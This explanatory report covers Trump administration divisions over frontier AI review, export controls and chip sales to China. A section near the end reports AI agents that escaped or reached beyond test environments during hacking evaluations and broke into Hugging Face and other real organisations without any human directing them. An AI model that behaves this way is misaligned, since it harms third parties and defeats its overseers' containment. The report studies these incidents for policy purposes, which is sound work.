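# Divisions inside the Trump administration over AI: security oversight, minimal regulation and competition with China

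## Who makes US policy on frontier AI?

Since 2025, Trump administration officials have disagreed over whether the federal government should examine the most capable AI models for security risks before companies release them, or regulate as little as possible so that American companies stay ahead of China. They also disagree, along different lines, over how much American AI technology China may buy or rent. The White House denies any rift. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the Commerce Department and the White House's technology office were competing for influence. A spokesperson told Axios, which published the story, "This is fake news." A month later, Curi (2026) described "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

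A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as also building such models. Pre-release review is government testing of a model before the company offers it to the public. Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods and technology abroad. In AI, they have mostly covered the advanced chips that companies use to train and run their models.

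Congress has passed no law that requires developers to get a license for frontier models or submit them for testing. Federal policy has therefore come from the executive branch, which uses powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is a presidential instruction to federal agencies. It can tell them what to prioritise and how to use their existing powers, but it cannot by itself place a new legal duty on a company. President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of especially large models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, as Bloomberg Law explained in *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).

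President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 (the June order) invokes no such statute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Under one clause, the section on this framework cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

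Export controls are legally binding. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces regulations that require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". BIS can act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

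On June 12, 2026, Commerce used such a letter on an AI model for the first time. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

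The legal basis for such a letter is doubtful. Commerce cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that risk reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person worldwide.

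It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside the rules when no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to remote access. This suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still finds the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's output might meet that definition if it helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, argues that the letter restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular outputs, and that BIS's own rules do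 not count merely potential access as a release. On the letter's wording, the essay's argument seems stronger. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down. But a company that receives such a letter must comply or risk a violation long before a court rules.

Procurement gives the government power only over companies that want federal business. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed that agencies contract only with developers whose language models are "free from top-down ideological bias". Agencies can also try to exclude a supplier, as the Pentagon did in early 2026 when it tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein calls that step legally dubious, and the company was still fighting it in court in June.

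Emergency powers look stronger than they probably are. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, went through the likely statutes a month before the June order and found none that would comfortably support compulsory vetting. The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, and its main purpose is to secure supplies for national defence:

- Title I lets the president direct companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts.
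- Title III lets him encourage production of critical goods with grants and loan guarantees.
- Title VII lets the government gather information from firms, for example by inspecting their books and records, mainly to find weak points in supply chains.

Biden's disclosure rule already stretched the act, and compelling a company to hand over an unreleased model for testing would stretch it further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most US sanctions, may be limited by its Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the amendment bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers.

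Ball and Frazier's shortlist left out export controls, which Commerce turned to five weeks later. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an earlier memorandum on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, listed the export regulations among the most promising existing tools. It also concluded that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation.

The administration has relied most on voluntary agreements. Leading developers already let the Commerce Department test their models, and the June order extends that approach. So does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of company commitments dated September 29, 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. None of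 these arrangements creates a legal duty. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reads the June order as leaving developers free to release a model over the government's objections, at the risk of legal and financial backlash.

### What each body controls

The Commerce Department has the strongest powers over frontier AI. It houses both BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models. The administration renamed the center CAISSI in 2026, when it adopted the term "super intelligence". CAISI has technical expertise but cannot compel companies to act, because it cannot issue regulations, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. BIS does have that power, but it relies on others for expertise. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, he answered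 that CAISI was responsible for assessments.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises and coordinates. An anonymous source described it to Curi as a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory authority. The source is on one side of a rivalry, but is right that OSTP lacks that authority.

Many of the other roles in frontier AI policy come from the June order, which gave tasks to a long list of security and economic officials. The order refers to the "Secretary of War" because the Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a memorandum the same month, the president told national security agencies to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models against foreign adversaries, according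 to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

| Body | What it can do about AI | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| BIS (Commerce) | Writes and enforces export controls; can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter | Lawyers dispute its authority over models and remote access |
| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests US and foreign models; signs voluntary testing agreements with developers | Cannot issue rules or compel a company to hand over a model |
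| OSTP (White House) | Advises the president, coordinates agencies and helps draft legislative proposals | Has no regulatory authority |
| National Security Council (White House) | Coordinates security policy; the national security adviser co-signed the Action Plan | Acts through other agencies |
| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws; helps design pre-release review; administers sanctions | Companies join the clearinghouse by choice; sanctions law exempts "informational materials" |
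| Pentagon | Buys AI systems and can try to exclude suppliers; oversees the National Security Agency (NSA) | Reaches companies mainly through contracts |
| Intelligence agencies | The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | The designation leads only to voluntary review |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (Homeland Security) | Issues binding security directives to civilian agencies; helps design pre-release review | The directives bind agencies, not AI companies |
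| National cyber director (White House) | Advises on the clearinghouse, the review and the choice of covered models | Has only a consultative role under the June order |
| White House chief of staff | Has a say in the review's design, through the national cyber director | Has no legal power over companies; influence depends on access to the president |

The order's term "covered frontier model" is narrower than the everyday term "frontier model". It depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

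The order also separated review from enforcement. Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the framework, while Commerce is consulted through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. Yet Commerce holds the only power that has forced a company to withdraw a frontier model, and it used that power ten days after Trump signed the order. In October 2026 Trump also created an interagency task force on "super intelligence". He put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge, rather than Commerce or OSTP, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

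### The policy of 2025

Trump began by revoking Biden's 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through a section of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In a later order, the White House attributed the repeal to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23. That order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". It also gave the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan.

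On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security". The testing of models continued, however. According to the same statement, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

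The Action Plan of July 2025 has the same two sides, at greater length. Its first policy section, under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", declares AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommends that:

- the White House budget office work with all agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI;
- agencies with AI-related funds take a state's AI laws into account when they award money;
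- the FTC review investigations begun under Biden, so that they do not "unduly burden AI innovation".

The plan also warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for those risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers to do the work. It reasons that because US models are the most advanced, their dangers are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. On trade, too, the plan has competing aims. It calls for exporting American chips, models and software to allies, and for tighter enforcement to keep advanced chips from adversaries. That distinction became harder to maintain once the administration began deciding on particular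 chip sales to China.

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, signed the plan with David Sacks, then the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. The three could all sign it because it required little of anyone. It set no deadline for testing, no conditions for releasing a model, and no rule for what should happen if an evaluation revealed a serious danger. These gaps mattered little until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than earlier models could.

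The last major document of 2025 dealt with state AI regulation. Congress had considered a moratorium on such regulation but dropped it after pushback, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Trump's order of December 11, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tried to achieve part of the moratorium's aim by executive action. It argues that 50 different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" as one that might force models to give false answers.

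A president cannot strike down state laws by decree, so the order works through agencies. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws, and states with laws on the list were to lose eligibility for part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices already overrides them. Trump's advisers were also to draft legislation for a single national framework, but it was not to override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, by the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues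 (2025), expected legal hurdles and called the order's full impact uncertain.

The December order names the special adviser for AI and crypto in nearly every operative section, usually alongside the president's science, economic or legal advisers, and gives no specific task to any national security office. The June order, issued less than six months later, does not mention the special adviser. Two of the three officials it puts in charge of designing the review act through the NSA and CISA.

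## Which officials are on which side?

Few of these officials have publicly stated their views on reviewing AI models, so reporters have relied on anonymous sources to identify most of their positions. The disagreement over chip sales to China is better documented, because the Treasury secretary and the president both described it on the record in November 2026.

### Reviewing frontier models

Reporters usually put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff until November 2026, in the oversight camp, which favours pre-release review. Curi reported in October that the two had privately encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews that the Commerce Department manages.

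Bessent has no formal responsibility for testing AI, but he took an interest in the spring, when he worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. By June he was also the official who heard Amazon's concerns about safety at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The same article said Wiles did not usually deal with AI day to day. But The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months and says she coordinated the departments working on AI.

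Wiles has also publicly limited how far she would go. On May 6 she wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, took this as a rebuke to Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who had suggested that the government might license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Senior White House officials quoted by TechCentral.ie put Wiles and Bessent in a "middle camp" that wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily. That seems fair, since the two are the best-known supporters of oversight but have backed something much weaker than a licence.

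David Sacks, a venture capitalist, is the best-known member of the minimal-regulation camp, which opposes new AI rules or regulators. He ran AI policy from inside the White House until late March, when he stepped down as Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto and joined a presidential advisory council. In May he helped persuade Trump not to sign an early version of the June order. In September he told ministers from the G20 countries that he opposed a new regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, reportedly still promotes Sacks's approach inside the White House.

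Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, used the same G20 meeting to credit American progress to "flexible policy frameworks". He had signed the 2025 Action Plan, which recommended voluntary testing, so he does not oppose all review. His reported rivalry with Commerce looks more like a contest for influence than a disagreement about policy. Kratsios ran the first day of the summit, with Elon Musk and other executives appearing by video. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ran the second and told Axios that his own guests were coming "only in person".

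Scott Kupor, who came from Silicon Valley to run the federal government's personnel office, speaks for the president's new task force. Curi calls him a co-chair, although Trump had named other leaders, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Kupor objects mainly to a single fixed set of rules, arguing that regulation based on a "static set of knowledge" would soon have unintended consequences. He told Curi that the group might end up dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. He and other officials also think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards could expose executives to serious liability under securities law.

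Clayton's view of pre-release review is harder to establish. Curi described him as the new "AI czar" and expected him to bring cohesion to the task force, much as he coordinates the intelligence agencies, but this description of his job gives little indication of what he will recommend.

Vice President JD Vance has leaned towards minimal regulation in his public remarks. Two weeks before he praised the Accord's cooperative approach, he questioned why AI companies had suddenly become so keen on restraint, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

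Two officials do not fit either camp well. The first is Lutnick. Raw Story, summarising an investigation in The Atlantic, wrote that he wants Washington to stay out of the industry's way. Yet his department reviews AI models, and by October it had reviewed leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lutnick also signed the June letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models. One senior official praised him for it at the time, telling Axios, "He's fixing a problem." Perhaps Lutnick dislikes new rules and regulators but is comfortable using powers that Commerce already holds, though he has not said so.

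Reports conflict on where Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, stands. TechCentral.ie reported that he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were "AI hawks" who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared China would get hold of them. The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* carried a nearly identical quotation from an unnamed official, so the two articles may well rest on one source. In October, Curi grouped Michael with Sacks as wary of slowing development or of rules that would reduce competition. Michael may have changed his mind between reports, or he may hold both views, since an official can want to keep a dangerous model away from China without wanting a regulator to approve every American release.

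Trump has moved between the camps. On May 21 he said he had put off signing the order because the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that". Twelve days later he signed the June order, which kept a voluntary review. On September 14 he wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail the technology needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By then his senior officials had spent months meeting almost daily to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). He signed the Accord two weeks after the post.

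### Selling chips to China

The officials are divided differently over chips. Bessent told CNBC on November 13 that he was "frustrated" with Commerce for delaying export controls on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. He claimed that the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had agreed with him for months (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

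Citing six unnamed officials, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Bessent had the support of Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser. At an earlier meeting, Clayton had pressed Lutnick to act. Lutnick was the only holdout in the Cabinet group and warned that new controls would start a trade war. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

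Bessent has argued for enforcing limits on advanced chips, but not for ending chip sales to China. On November 15 he said of a bill in Congress to tighten chip controls, "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, 2026). Five days later he said that sales of Nvidia's older chips to China needed no further restrictions (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). By then Commerce had issued a new rule on high-end chips, so he may have felt that he had won.

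Bessent told CNBC that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chip above the H100. But Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more capable H200 in return for a 25% payment to the government. Caputo and Curi report that Trump nonetheless approved action against suspected diversion three times in 2026: in May, in August and on November 5.

Vance has taken no clear side between Bessent and Lutnick. On November 25 he said Nvidia's chips were helping the United States stay ahead of China and must not "fall into the wrong hands". Gooding reports in *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales* that he expected the company to take compliance seriously.

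In the table, "reportedly" marks a position based on unnamed officials or second-hand accounts. A dash means that Caputo and Curi do not place the official in the chip dispute.

| Official | Reviewing frontier models | Selling AI chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Reportedly encourages voluntary review | Publicly wants existing limits enforced; sees no need for a new law |
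| Susie Wiles, chief of staff until November 2026 | Reportedly encourages voluntary review; publicly opposes "picking winners and losers" | – |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | His department runs the reviews; reportedly wants Washington to stay out of the way | Reportedly resists tighter controls |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state and national security adviser | Signed the 2025 Action Plan, which backed voluntary testing | Reportedly favours tighter controls |
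| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Reportedly wants tighter restrictions on models like Mythos | Reportedly favours tighter controls |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | Reports conflict | – |
| Michael Kratsios, OSTP director | Publicly favours "flexible" policy; signed the Action Plan | – |
| Scott Kupor, task force | Publicly opposes a fixed set of rules | – |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Helps lead the task force; own view unclear | Reportedly pressed Commerce to act |
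| JD Vance, vice president | Publicly prefers cooperation with companies to regulation | Publicly wants Nvidia to comply with controls |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | Publicly opposes a new regulator | – |
| Donald Trump, president | Signed an order for voluntary review; dismisses fears of catastrophe | Allowed H200 sales; reportedly approved tighter controls three times |

Officials who are strict about AI models are not always strict about chips. Bessent and Hegseth are roughly consistent across the two, but Lutnick is not. In June he used export controls to restrict an American company's models, yet he reportedly spent much of the year resisting the use of the same powers against a company that buys American chips. Both decisions concerned what foreigners could obtain, so a general attitude to security cannot explain the difference. His reported warning about a trade war suggests that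 officials' positions also depend on how much friction with China they will accept, not only on how much speed they would give up for security.

Musk, who advises Trump informally, breaks the pattern in another way. He lobbied against the voluntary testing order in May. But he supported tighter controls on chips when Trump called him from the Oval Office on November 5, according to Caputo and Curi. These positions are consistent, because someone who thinks the main danger is losing to China has reason to oppose both delays for American developers and sales to China of the hardware it lacks.

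Bessent and Lutnick differ less on model review than on chips, and their public quarrel is about China. Both work with a voluntary review system, and there is no evidence that Lutnick is trying to end it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wants to use frontier models in military operations, an interest no other department shares to the same degree. In early 2026 this led to a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use. Hegseth cut ties with the company after it refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Raw Story's summary of The Atlantic's reporting. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was part of the same dispute, which had reached court by mid-April.

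In this dispute a company was trying to restrain the government, whereas arguments about pre-release review concern whether the government may restrain a company. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI and was reportedly asking for more limits on who else could have it. Neither aim puts it squarely in the oversight camp or the minimal-regulation camp. It could want both simply because it wants the most capable models for itself and wants to deny them to China.

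The dispute soon drew in the rest of the administration. On April 17 Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An unnamed Trump adviser told Axios, "This is a big problem. Everyone's complaining" (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). Before the meeting, both sides tried to separate the Pentagon's fight from Anthropic's dealings with other agencies.

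They succeeded only in part. Commerce kept reviewing Anthropic's models but also sent the company the June letter. A source told Axios at the time that people saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, who had publicly expressed disdain for the company. Five months later, the two men took the same side on chips.

### Populists and technology investors

Trump's supporters outside government are divided too. In the week Trump postponed the May order, Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, and more than 60 other loyalists published a letter urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Humans First, a conservative group whose slogan is that technology should serve humans and not replace them, organised the letter. On the other side, Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, contacted Trump to argue against the order, according to Kahn.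 Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models.

The populists were asking for considerably more than Bessent or Wiles. They wanted to require government approval of models, which is a form of licensing and much closer to the idea Wiles had rebuked Hassett for. The populists' reasons also differed from Bessent's. He was worried about cyberattacks on banks, while Kahn describes a Republican base concerned about jobs, children's mental health, education and nearby data centres. Kahn adds that many religious Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god".

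Republican voters appear to side with the populists. A poll published on May 22 by the Future of Life Institute found that 79% of them favoured government safety testing before AI models are released, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns about AI's risks to humanity, so it had an interest in the result, and people often agree with a safety measure when a pollster proposes one. Still, the wording alone is unlikely to explain majorities that large. The investors, however, have been able to telephone the president on the day of a decision, which the populists mostly could not do.

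### The denials

The White House has repeatedly denied these divisions. In June Axios reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Liz Huston, a spokesperson, replied that the president's team, "including Secretary Bessent and Sean Cairncross", was working closely together. At the G20 summit in September, another spokesperson dismissed Curi's report of a rift as fake news, and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." Kupor said in October that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else", but he accepted in the same interview that people had different views.

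Commerce's denial in November was more specific. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent had asked Lutnick at a White House meeting why Megaspeed was not on the government's list of restricted companies. "This is false," a Commerce spokesperson said. "Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation." Bessent's criticism on television two days later shows that he was willing to disagree with Commerce publicly, but it does not prove that this exchange took place.

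Trump himself then described the split as he left for Asia on November 16, telling reporters that one of his advisers "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup with China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. He said he understood both sides and would make a decision. His remarks make it hard to believe any denial of a division over chips. On model review, the officials who describe a serious rift remain anonymous, while those who speak under their own names mostly say there is none.

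## What is the case for government review of frontier models?

The oversight camp's argument, as its members' remarks and actions in 2026 suggest, has four premises:

1. New frontier models can find and exploit software flaws at a scale that human hackers cannot match.
2. The companies that build the models know this before the government does.
3. Banks, utilities and government agencies that get early access to a model can repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable.
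4. Companies do not have enough reason to wait for those repairs before they release a model.

If all four claims are true, the government should see such models before the public does. The evidence for the first is strong. The other three are only partly true, and the fourth supports a stricter policy than the voluntary review that Bessent and Wiles have backed.

### What Anthropic disclosed in April

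On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical reasons. When a user asked it to, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

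An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. They also ran their models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash the models could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

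It probably mattered as much to officials that the work was cheap and took little skill. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

The model's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, so another developer could unintentionally produce a similar jump with its next general-purpose model.

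Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a product it hoped to sell, and it could describe only a small fraction of the flaws because over 99% were still unpatched. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that outsiders could later confirm that it had them. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The model could not turn every flaw it found into a working attack. It failed, for example, with one in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

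Despite those reservations, the first premise looks sound, because hackers had already used a weaker model in a spying campaign. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool in a campaign against about 30 organisations, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

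### How Treasury and the banks responded

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of some of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Regulators class all the banks involved as important to the stability of the financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about that system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

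Anonymous sources described the meeting, and Hassett also confirmed it on Fox News, saying its purpose was to make the bankers aware of the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

One senior White House official called Mythos a "red flashing light", and officials held urgent calls around the clock for days, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) summarises the Journal's article. Wiles was receptive to Bessent's fears for the banks and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, Axios reported. At the end of April, the national cyber director's office began working with the major developers. The companies gave feedback on wording and said what they would not accept, according to TechCentral.ie.

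### AI agents that left their test environments

In July, officials received a different kind of evidence. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and developers test their hacking skills in computer environments meant to be sealed off from the internet. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped one of these environments and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, an executive at the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

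No one had told the agents to attack these companies. They were trying to do well on a test of hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards, and looked for help outside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and concludes that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models had broken into real organisations. The models had reached the internet without forcing their way out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left access open. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In the most serious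 case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

More cases became public in September. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI had known about an earlier incident for weeks and had not disclosed it. Independent researchers also found traces of agents that seemed to be OpenAI's on several more websites (Fortune, 2026). On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Reuters.

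Raw Story's summary says the Hugging Face incident deepened officials' fear of models operating outside human control. It also says the National Security Agency and the CIA have sometimes helped White House teams, Vance among them, study how hostile governments might use AI against power grids and water systems.

However, the incidents are awkward evidence for pre-release review because they all happened during testing. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that it never intended to release to the public, so a review triggered by a planned release would not have covered it. The July events make a better case for government oversight of how companies test and contain their models than for a check just before launch.

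### Do companies know first?

Companies are the first to know what their models can do. Anthropic and some of its partners had been using Mythos Preview to look for flaws for several weeks before Anthropic told the public. The government also had some early knowledge. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the model's restricted release, mentions "ongoing discussions" with US officials about its offensive and defensive abilities. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the Treasury meeting undoubtedly grew out of those talks. The officials learned early because Anthropic chose to tell them, and another company might not have done so.

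It is less clear that companies know how their models behave. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs of trouble, but by OpenAI's own account, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what the signs meant. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents. Anthropic did not discover incidents dating back to April until late July, and did not find the one from January until August. The two victims it managed to reach in July had not noticed the incidents.

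Sometimes a company knows about a problem with its model and the government does not. Pre-release review helps in those cases by making disclosure routine. When neither knows, only better monitoring inside the company would help.

### Does a head start help defenders?

Anthropic's restricted release tested the idea. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, so whoever has the model first has the advantage.

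Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did. But they worry that attackers might gain more during the transition if developers release models carelessly. That is a good reason to delay a release, though it does not show how long the delay should be.

Repairs started slowly. When Anthropic made its announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. People have to confirm each serious flaw, report it, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic's policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. The June order's 30 days are enough to fix the worst flaws in the most important systems, but probably not to clear a backlog of thousands.

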